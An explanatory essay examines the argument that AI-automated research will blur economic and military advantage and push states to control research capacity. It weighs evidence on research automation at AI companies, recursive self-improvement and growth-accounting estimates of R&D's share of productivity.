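# AI-automated research and development as a source of both economic and military advantage

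## The argument and its terms

Governments have long paid for science and engineering because they produce both wealth and weapons. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now argue that advanced AI will strengthen a country mainly by speeding up this work, and that the same systems can produce new weapons about as readily as new industries. If they are right, a country that builds up its AI for economic growth also increases its capacity to develop weapons, whether or not it intends to.

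A large computing centre that runs AI systems able to do research could work on a battery in the morning and, for a navy, on a torpedo in the afternoon. For the battery, the systems would read the literature on electrolytes, simulate a few thousand candidates and pick twenty for a chemistry laboratory to make. For the torpedo, they would search for a quieter propeller shape. Both jobs would use the same chips, AI models and electricity supply, with only the question and the data changed. The jobs may also overlap, since some torpedoes run on batteries.

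The people who make the argument rarely set it out in steps, but it needs four premises:

1. AI can do much of the work of research.
2. A large part of the advantage that AI gives a country comes this way, through faster science and engineering.
3. The same capacity for research yields both new industries and new weapons.
4. A lead in that capacity lasts long enough to matter.

The argument has two conclusions. Conclusion A is that military and economic advantage will become harder to distinguish. Conclusion B is that states will treat research capacity as a strategic asset (roughly, something too important to national rivalry to leave to the market) and will take control of it.

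A reader can accept some of the premises and reject others. Premise 1 might be true but unimportant, because AI could do a great deal of research while most of its value to a country came from work such as answering telephones and driving lorries. Economists who doubt premise 2 expect roughly this. Premise 3 is easy to accept for the computing centre but harder to accept for the research it produces. A torpedo design is far from a working torpedo, and further still from the sudden "wonder weapon" that the research institute RAND counts among the security problems of advanced AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of opinion, the "replacement doctrine", whose members expect AI to speed up science and growth but not to produce military technology that lets one country prevail over all the others.

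Doubts about premise 4 often concern what counts as a lead. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage on one AI model becomes military domination. He also asks why the story leaves out manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics. These are fair questions, and we can't answer any of them by ranking AI models.

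Conclusion A could hold even if every lead were short, since the same machines would still serve the car maker and the navy. Conclusion B depends much more on premise 4, because a government gains little by guarding an advantage that its rivals will match in a few weeks. It also assumes that governments take control of whatever matters greatly to their security. The list of premises omits this assumption, and governments sometimes buy what they need instead.

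### Terms

Research and development (R&D) is organised work to find new knowledge and turn it into products, processes or weapons. *AI-automated R&D* means research tasks in any field that AI systems carry out with little human input, such as proposing electrolytes for a battery. The similar term *AI R&D automation* refers only to the part of this work that improves AI itself, such as finding a cheaper way to train next year's AI model.

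The difference matters because evidence about AI research does not fully apply to other fields. Nearly all the work of improving an AI model happens on a computer, while chemistry requires laboratory experiments, medicine requires trials with patients, and torpedoes must eventually be tested at sea. An AI system's ability to run an AI laboratory is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that the system could do research in chemistry or naval engineering.

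The payoffs also differ. A better AI model strengthens a country only when someone puts it to use, for example in developing a battery or a torpedo. Automating AI R&D may let better systems produce still better ones, and that possibility is the main reason to think a small lead could grow. Amadori and colleagues also distinguish improving AI from applying it when they describe the "dominance doctrine", the view that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will overpower the rest. Its adherents expect automated AI research to make the leader's lead impossible to close, and they separately expect the leader to use its AI to develop and operate weapons.

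*Research capacity* is everything that AI-automated R&D needs: computing power, model weights, algorithmic knowledge, skilled people, data and experimental facilities. It includes the chemistry laboratory that makes the twenty electrolytes as well as the computing centre. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and they are stored in a file that a thief can copy. Any part of research capacity can be a *bottleneck*, a step that does not speed up when the others do and so limits the speed of the whole process.

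The *research channel* is the route by which AI gives a country advantage through faster science and engineering. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, presents a strong version of this idea, predicting that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. The rival route is *broad automation*, the use of AI to do ordinary work outside research, such as processing invoices or sorting parcels. *Dual-use* describes anything with both civilian and military uses.

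*State control* means any binding government power over an asset, from a licence requirement up to ownership. Nationalisation, where the state owns the asset or commands it directly, is the strongest form, but a government can come close to it with lesser powers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) gives an American example. Under the Defense Production Act, the executive can compel companies to accept national defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential materials and services. By monopolising the necessary computing power, it might be able to stop anyone outside a government project from training the most capable models, without taking ownership of any company.

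### Where the argument comes from

In an influential early study for Harvard's Belfer Center in 2017, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan argued that AI would affect national security through military, information and economic superiority, and they treated the military and economic parts separately. They thought future AI could matter at least as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had. But their examples of what existing AI could already do were analysing satellite images and defending computer networks, both labour-intensive jobs that a machine might take over. Such broad automation inside the security services could give a country all three kinds of superiority without AI ever inventing anything.

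The people who run AI companies have done much to promote the idea that research is AI's most valuable use. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has for years described his company's plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that superintelligent tools could massively accelerate scientific discovery and thereby increase prosperity. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, though he strongly doubted that anyone could get 100 years' worth in one. All three run companies that sell AI, so these are statements of ambition as much as forecasts.

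Amodei also draws the military conclusion in *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he imagines democracies with the "economic and military strength" to resist autocracies and perhaps turn their superiority in AI into a durable advantage. Fortune (2026) reported that in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he warned that a "country of geniuses in a data center", which the earlier essay imagined curing diseases, might be the most serious national security threat in a century.

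Leopold Aschenbrenner had already combined new weapons and rapid industrial growth in a single account. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says this was because he had sought outside comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, he then launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI) alongside a 165-page series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. He therefore had a financial stake in the forecast. AGI here means AI that can do most of the mental work people do, and superintelligence means AI vastly smarter than people.

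The first step in his argument is the automation of AI R&D. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter, describes an AI researcher's job as reading papers, thinking up questions, writing experiments, interpreting the results and starting again, all of which a machine could do without hands. Aschenbrenner expected tens of millions of AI chips to be available by 2027. At 2024 prices, these could generate about a trillion tokens (fragments of words) an hour. He supposes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the chips would do the thinking of nearly 200 million people. He sets aside half of the chips for experiments, which leaves about 100 million automated researchers, compared with a few hundred human ones at a leading AI laboratory at the time.

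These researchers then improve the algorithms. Aschenbrenner put the existing rate of progress at half an order of magnitude a year, so the same computing power went about three times as far each year. Ten years at that rate multiply efficiency by 100,000. He thinks the automated researchers could probably make those ten years of progress in under one, which would result in superintelligence. He points out that this pace would require only a tenfold speed-up from a millionfold increase in effort.

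Aschenbrenner then extends the argument beyond AI research. He expects developers to apply superintelligence to other fields and soon solve robotics, because he regards it as mainly a problem of algorithms. In factories, AI would first replace the human managers, and robots would later replace the workers. Once robots could build more robot factories, labour shortages would no longer limit output, and he thinks economic growth could reach 30% a year or more.

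Military research accelerates along with other research. In a later chapter, Aschenbrenner imagines a century of military technology arriving in less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to the twenty- or thirty-year lead that, by his account, the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The robot factories could also produce interceptors by the million and drones by the billion. The research therefore supplies both the designs and the industry to mass-produce them, which is the most ambitious form of premise 3.

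The Gulf War is one lopsided case, and the comparison credits the whole result to equipment. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes Germany's Blitzkrieg as a new way of organising motor vehicles and radios, which fits that explanation less well (CSET 2021). CSET adds that the Industrial Revolution changed what national power consisted of, by making industrial capacity and access to certain resources central, and that such broad effects take longer to appear. A country might have better designs for some years before its army or economy had reorganised around them.

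Aschenbrenner states many of the weak points himself. The most important, he says, is that automated researchers would have no more computing power for experiments than human ones, so a million times the effort cannot bring a million times the progress. He credits the best version of this objection to his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the companies produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributes this to the academics' lack of computing power. Aschenbrenner answers that many of them worked on the wrong problems and that none had access to the companies' accumulated knowledge. He also expects automated researchers to waste far fewer experiments, enough to get ten times as much out of the same chips. That figure was untested when he wrote. He based it on his own judgement and on conversations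 with colleagues, who thought that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well could save a factor of three to ten on most projects.

Ideas also get harder to find as a field matures. Aschenbrenner accepts this and asks whether each tenfold gain in efficiency takes more or less than ten times the effort of the last. He estimates that algorithmic efficiency rose a hundredfold in four years while the research staff of a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. On those numbers, efficiency is growing faster than effort, and progress could sustain itself. But he counts only people as effort. His own figures have computing power growing about as fast as algorithmic efficiency over the same period, and elsewhere in the chapter he treats researchers and computing power as complements, each of which needs the other. If the extra computing power produced much of the hundredfold gain, adding researchers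 alone would raise efficiency less than he calculates.

He makes other concessions. The last tenth of a researcher's job may resist automation for a year or two, in which case he would expect AI research to run at 1.5 to 2 times its old speed in 2026 or 2027, more than 3 times a year later, and 10 times only in 2028 or 2029. Developing robots might take a few more years, and regulation could slow growth in the civilian economy, though he suspects that competition would remove such barriers to military production first. He also grants that the limits of science are unknown. He does not take an American lead for granted, because China could build power stations faster and steal the algorithms, or steal the model weights and use them to start its own automated research. His version of premise 4 therefore depends on security as much as on talent.

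He presents Conclusion B as a prediction. *The Project*, the fourth chapter, forecasts some form of American government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks literal nationalisation is possible but instead expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture of AI laboratories, cloud companies and the state. He places superintelligence in a category "more like nukes than the internet". He expects civilian uses mostly to wait until the danger has passed, much as Boeing built bombers with the military before it used the technology for the 707 airliner.

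*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says electricity is a better comparison for AI than the Manhattan Project. Tanks, missiles and the factories that make them all depend on electricity, yet private inventors and companies developed and spread it, and the government remained a customer, as it did with steel and computing. The post argues that large-scale nationalisation is costly and that a state can keep its secrets and its technological superiority without it. This is a strong argument against a government takeover, but a weaker one against licences, export rules and security requirements, which cost a state far less than ownership and would still count as control.

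## What automated research is and how far it has come

Premise 1 is that AI can do much of the work of research. If it can't, a government has little reason to guard AI research capacity, let alone seize it. By November 2026 the premise looked largely true for some kinds of work and unproven for others. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing most of the company's code, and an OpenAI model had produced hundreds of mathematics papers, but AI had achieved much less in laboratory science.

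### The stages of a research project

Developing a battery illustrates the steps of research. Researchers choose a question, such as why the battery loses charge in the cold. They form a hypothesis, perhaps that a certain additive would keep the electrolyte fluid, and design an experiment that could prove it wrong. A laboratory runs the experiment and a chemist analyses the readings. To check the result, a second laboratory repeats the work, or an engineer builds the battery and tests whether it still holds its charge after 500 cycles.

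AI can help with any of these stages without being able to do them all. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reviews each stage of AI research. It cites an early experiment on generating ideas, in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard tests of an AI model), sometimes more accurately than human experts. Designing an AI experiment largely means writing code and assembling data, and AI coding tools have improved a lot. Running the experiment can be as simple as starting the program, but a large training run spreads over many machines, and people have to watch for signs of failure and step in. Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI helps with that. AI systems already help analyze results by drawing graphs and looking for patterns across experiments.

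As AI takes over more stages of research, people may move towards checking that the machines have designed and run the experiments correctly. AI has begun to do some of this checking too. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and close to 100% of the time fifteen months later. Rerunning code is the easy part of checking, though, and can't show that the question was sensible or that the data were sound.

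Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how much of it AI has taken over. At level 2, AI "assists" by speeding up parts of a task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large chunks under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. At level 5 it works with little or no human involvement. AI-automated R&D therefore means level 5, and perhaps the more independent end of level 4.

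Epoch AI, a research institute, drew up the list because benchmarks mostly cover what is easy to measure. A model that can adjust a small language model may still be unable to run five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. Epoch AI admits that its ratings are subjective and that future AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research.

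### What one slow stage does to the total

Suppose a battery project takes 100 days, and 40 of them are spent charging and discharging test cells, which nobody can speed up. If AI does the other 60 days of work 100 times faster, that work takes 0.6 days and the whole project takes 40.6 days, which is about 2.5 times faster. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the project would still take 40 days.

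Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share *f* of the time can't be sped up and the rest runs *s* times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

| Share of time that can't be sped up | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
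| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

For the battery project, AI that works 100 times faster is hardly better than AI that works 10 times faster. Cutting the slow share from 40% to 10% would help far more. Once AI is fast, a country may gain more from a faster test laboratory than from a smarter model.

The law treats the project as fixed, but researchers can rearrange it. They might use simulations to reject bad candidates earlier, or test 200 cells at once instead of 20. AI could also choose candidates so well that the laboratory has fewer to make. These changes all shrink *f*, though nobody knows how far it can shrink in most fields. Some steps will be hard to shorten. As Anthropic points out, more intelligence can't reveal a drug's effects over decades of use until those decades have passed.

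Anthropic has run into Amdahl's law in its own software development. Once Claude was producing code faster than people could read it, human review became a new bottleneck. An automated reviewer now reads each proposed change before it is merged. The company estimated in retrospect that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its public website. Automated review therefore eases the bottleneck but doesn't remove it, since the reviewer would have missed the other two thirds.

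### Where a computer can check the answer

Checking results in mathematics and programming takes little time or money because a computer can do much of it. An AI system can try a thousand approaches and keep those that pass, and its developer can train the next model on the successes. A laboratory would need far more time and money to learn as much from testing a thousand electrolytes.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The manuscripts include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.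 Even a Lean proof only guarantees that the conclusion follows from the premises as written, so mathematicians still have to decide whether the theorem means what its title suggests and whether it was worth proving. If even a modest fraction of the results are correct and worth proving, AI is already doing mathematics research on a scale that no department could match.

Progress in programming has been just as fast. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could handle tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of twelve hours a year after that. Because half the attempts at tasks of these lengths fail, someone has to check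 the results, which takes longer when there is no test to run.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same small research problem, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these results as real gains in training speed, since they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. Comparing the models is more informative because they all started from the same code.

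A more ambitious test covered most of a research project, from hypothesis to analysis. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents (copies of the model that work on their own for long periods) an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, and they designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

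Most research questions don't come with a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on this harder kind of work, using research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had written the original papers then judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and people who have just finished a paper on a question may be hard to please, though they are also the people most likely to notice a mistake.

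The agents could build the experiments but could not turn them into research that experts would accept. Anthropic has tried to measure the judgement they lacked directly. It showed various models the work leading up to 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the model or the human had chosen better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But in a separate set of 127 moments when the human's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. A researcher in the middle of a project doesn't know which kind of moment it is, so the 64% win rate overstates how useful a model's advice is.

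Anthropic argues that judgement about which problems to work on may matter less than people think, because big ideas arrive years apart and most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI could greatly speed up the field while people still choose the problems. Those people would become the bottleneck, but each could direct much more work than before.

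### Research that needs a laboratory

An AI system can't pipette, but it can tell a person how to. Hong and colleagues tested whether such help makes a difference in a randomised trial with novices and mid-2025 AI models in a wet laboratory, where people handle liquids and living cells. The AI had no significant effect on how well the novices did.

The trial measured something narrower than automated research, because human beginners did all the physical work. An experienced biologist might get more out of the same advice, or might not need it. The models were more than a year old by November 2026, and nobody had published a comparable trial with newer ones. The trial found no significant effect, but it could have missed a small benefit. The result is still evidence against the idea that a model's textbook knowledge can quickly make up for a lack of laboratory skill.

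A more favorable case came in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new system of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. A research group in Copenhagen then disputed how much credit Claude deserved. According to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the group says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Anthropic claimed only that Claude had helped, so both accounts could be true. But if the group is right, people had already done much of the work of finding the question and gathering the evidence, so we can infer little from the case about what Claude could have found alone.

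Anthropic expects systems that can automate AI research to have skills that carry over to the rest of science. That is plausible for reading, calculation and programming, but neither of these cases supports it for the rest of scientific work.

### Inside the AI companies

AI research is therefore the best test of premise 1, but CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the public evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The companies doing this research have reasons to sound impressive to investors and, at times, reassuring to governments.

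AI's contribution to research is easiest to measure in code. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

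In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which applies Epoch AI's scale to the company's own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic went through internal records, such as Slack messages, to see who was doing what. In August, Claude was leading 26% of the work (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. It was at least collaborating (level 3) on more than 90%, and it was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

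Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI work, and that the industry has no standard method for making companies' figures comparable. The index also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% were a share of working time, Claude did that work instantly and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of only 1.35 times. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with the other 74%, or lower, because people spend time supervising it.

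In the same month, OpenAI similarly claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Since this counts only the successes, the agents finished fewer than half of all such tasks without help, so the comparison to an intern seems fair. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

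The companies' employees give much higher estimates. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though the company thought the true gain was somewhat lower. By October, staff using the best internal model put the figure at around twelve times on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but programmers may be no better at judging their own speed. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR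 (2026) asked the company to survey more people and change how it framed the questions.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models and records of computing power, and conducted about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main findings at length. On an index that combines many benchmark scores, Anthropic's models improved after October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3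 or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate as about 80%, again with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic had made roughly two years' progress in one, and on this estimate AI's help would explain most of the extra year. Staff told METR that the help came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone.

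Employees felt they were working twelve times as fast, but the company moved only twice as fast. Amdahl's law could explain this gap, because if the employees were right, about 45% of the whole process had not sped up at all. The employees may also have overestimated their speedup, and METR treated their answers as very weak evidence. Both explanations are probably partly true.

METR's estimate has weaknesses. Infobae reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning properly, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic,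 defended the removals in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

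KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgement that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic may have had a motive to exaggerate instead, since it was about to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Its estimate is far from certain, but it deserves more weight than the polls or the companies' own announcements.

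### How AI research could speed itself up

Better AI systems can help build still better ones, so faster AI research can lead to repeated gains. Chan and colleagues describe this as a recursive feedback loop. Writers on AI often call its end point *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system can design and build its own successor without people.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research, that doubling its ability halves the time a given amount of research takes, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 9 months, because the improved AI works twice as fast. The third takes a little under 7 months, and progress keeps speeding up. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the last, the second takes 18 months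 and the third takes 27, so progress slows down. If each needs exactly twice as much, every doubling takes 12 months.

A shortage of computing power for experiments also limits the loop, as Aschenbrenner conceded. If waiting for experiments takes up 40% of the time, doubling the AI's ability no longer halves the total, and by Amdahl's law each further doubling saves less. Chan and colleagues list shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work as reasons why the acceleration might be smaller than a simple account of the loop suggests.

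In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. METR's estimate of a doubled pace, published two months later, is consistent with that finding, because Anthropic made that progress while people still directed the research and its computing power was still growing. METR did not show that the pace would hold if those inputs stopped growing, as it would in a self-sustaining loop. METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025.

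Others take the same estimate as a serious warning. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR, but she had no part in the assessment and did not see the evidence that Anthropic removed. She compares the assessment's findings with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which the company reaches when its progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic stated in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July,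 although METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Extrapolating from one year of acceleration gives only weak evidence about the next, particularly when the first year's figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. But sceptics have also been wrong recently. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster of AI progress, had expected AI to speed the work up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data that would stop progress in the following 12 months and found no significant ones, but it changed its mind about them several times during the assessment and was not confident in that conclusion.

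A loop of this kind would improve AI models much sooner than it improved batteries. A battery laboratory could use the improved models immediately, but it would still have to put its test cells through 500 cycles. Anthropic accepts that physical and social bottlenecks would determine how quickly things changed for most people, even if AI were improving itself. It thinks progress in robotics might follow quickly, which would shorten some physical steps, but it offers no measurements of this.

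## How much of AI's economic value comes through research

Premise 2 is that a large part of the advantage a country could get from AI comes through faster research. On the economic side, the main argument against it is in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. They expect AI to create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs, and they criticize Amodei, Hassabis and Altman for promoting research as the main benefit without any rigorous economics to support the claim.

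The essay gives research a larger role than its title suggests. Erdil and Barnett think that if AI could do all R&D and people used it for nothing else, it would still add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth. The output of American businesses outside farming has grown by about 2.9% a year since 1987, so this would roughly double the rate. They deny only that research would be the most valuable use of such AI. Premise 2 requires only that "a large part" of the advantage come from research, so a reader could agree with them and still accept it.

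### How economists divide up growth

Economists estimate what research contributes through growth accounting, which starts from labour productivity, the output from an hour of work. Suppose each worker in a battery factory made 100 batteries a day last year and makes 102 this year. Some of the increase may come from extra machines and some from more experienced staff. Economists estimate how many batteries those changes should have added and call the rest growth in total factor productivity (TFP). TFP growth can come from research, such as work that produces a better electrode coating, but also from many other sources, such as a tidier factory floor or longer production runs.

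The same calculation works for a whole economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that American labour productivity grew by 2.2% in 2025. More capital per hour of work contributed 0.9 percentage points, a more skilled workforce 0.4 and total factor productivity (TFP) 0.8, which add up to slightly less than 2.2 because of rounding. Between 1987 and 2025, labour productivity grew by an average of 2.0% a year and TFP by 0.9%.

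Erdil and Barnett use slightly older figures, 1.9% and 0.8%, and estimate how much TFP growth comes from research. The Bureau attributes 0.2 points a year to R&D funded by private firms. For public R&D, Erdil and Barnett use a 2023 estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens, who attribute a quarter of TFP growth to it, or another 0.2 points. By these estimates, private and public R&D together account for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about a fifth.

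| Source of growth in US labour productivity | Points a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More capital per worker | about 0.95 | 50% |
| Private R&D | 0.2 | 11% |
| Public R&D | 0.2 | 11% |
| Rest of TFP (better management, learning on the job, spread of know-how) | 0.4 | 21% |
| Remainder, mostly a more skilled workforce | about 0.15 | 8% |
| Total | 1.9 | 100% |

### The case for broad automation

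Growth accounting describes the past, so Erdil and Barnett use elasticities to compare how AI might raise output through labour and through R&D. An input's elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. For labour in the United States it is about 0.6, so 10% more labour, with everything else unchanged, would raise output by about 6%. They put labour's elasticity at around five times that of R&D, which makes the R&D figure roughly 0.12, so 10% more R&D would raise output by only about 1.2%.

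The gap reflects the fact that Americans spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on researchers' labour. Erdil and Barnett advise automating whatever currently earns the most money. A much larger economy could then reinvest its output, and producers could learn from experience. Erdil and Barnett think growth might eventually reach at least ten times today's rate, mostly without formal R&D.

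Firms' spending offers some support for the estimates that extra capital accounts for half of productivity growth and private R&D for about a tenth. If returns diminish equally fast for both, firms ought to spend around five times as much on capital as on R&D. They spend about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on R&D. But firms invest for their own profit, and much of the benefit of a discovery goes to other people, so they would spend too little on research even if it mattered more than these estimates imply. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge this objection.

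Erdil and Barnett's other main argument is that by the time AI can do all of a researcher's work, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine. Many people expect AI to take over science before shops and offices, because they picture a scientist's job as mostly reasoning. Erdil and Barnett checked this picture against O\*NET, an American survey of what people do at work. It lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, such as handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples and writing grant applications. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of the tasks, and for only one of the five most important. They then had an AI model, GPT-4.5, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work needed physical presence or long, complicated work on a computer.

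Some of their labels are debatable. They classify planning and directing a study of a disease as requiring more than abstract reasoning, although much of that work is thinking and writing. Preparing a tissue sample, however, does require physical work.

Erdil and Barnett also consider whether the feedback loop in AI R&D makes it a special case. They had earlier estimated that if researchers' effort were the only input, runaway improvement without any new chips would be about as likely as not. They now think it unlikely, because experiments also need computing power. How much this need limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, and at that value the improvement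 would stop before AI software had become ten times more efficient. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research, so they don't rule out a value of 1 or more.

### Does the accounting miss some of the research?

The figure of one fifth is probably too low. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, the 0.2 points cover only spillovers, the benefits of research to firms other than the one that paid for it. The accounts record the original firm's profit from its own discoveries separately, as a return on capital, and the Bureau tells users to count both.

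FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, tracks how much firms' growing stock of R&D per hour worked has added to labour productivity. The index rose from 96.8 in 1987 to 100 in 2017, so the missing part adds only about 0.1 points a year. With that included, research explains 0.5 of the 1.9 points, or about a quarter.

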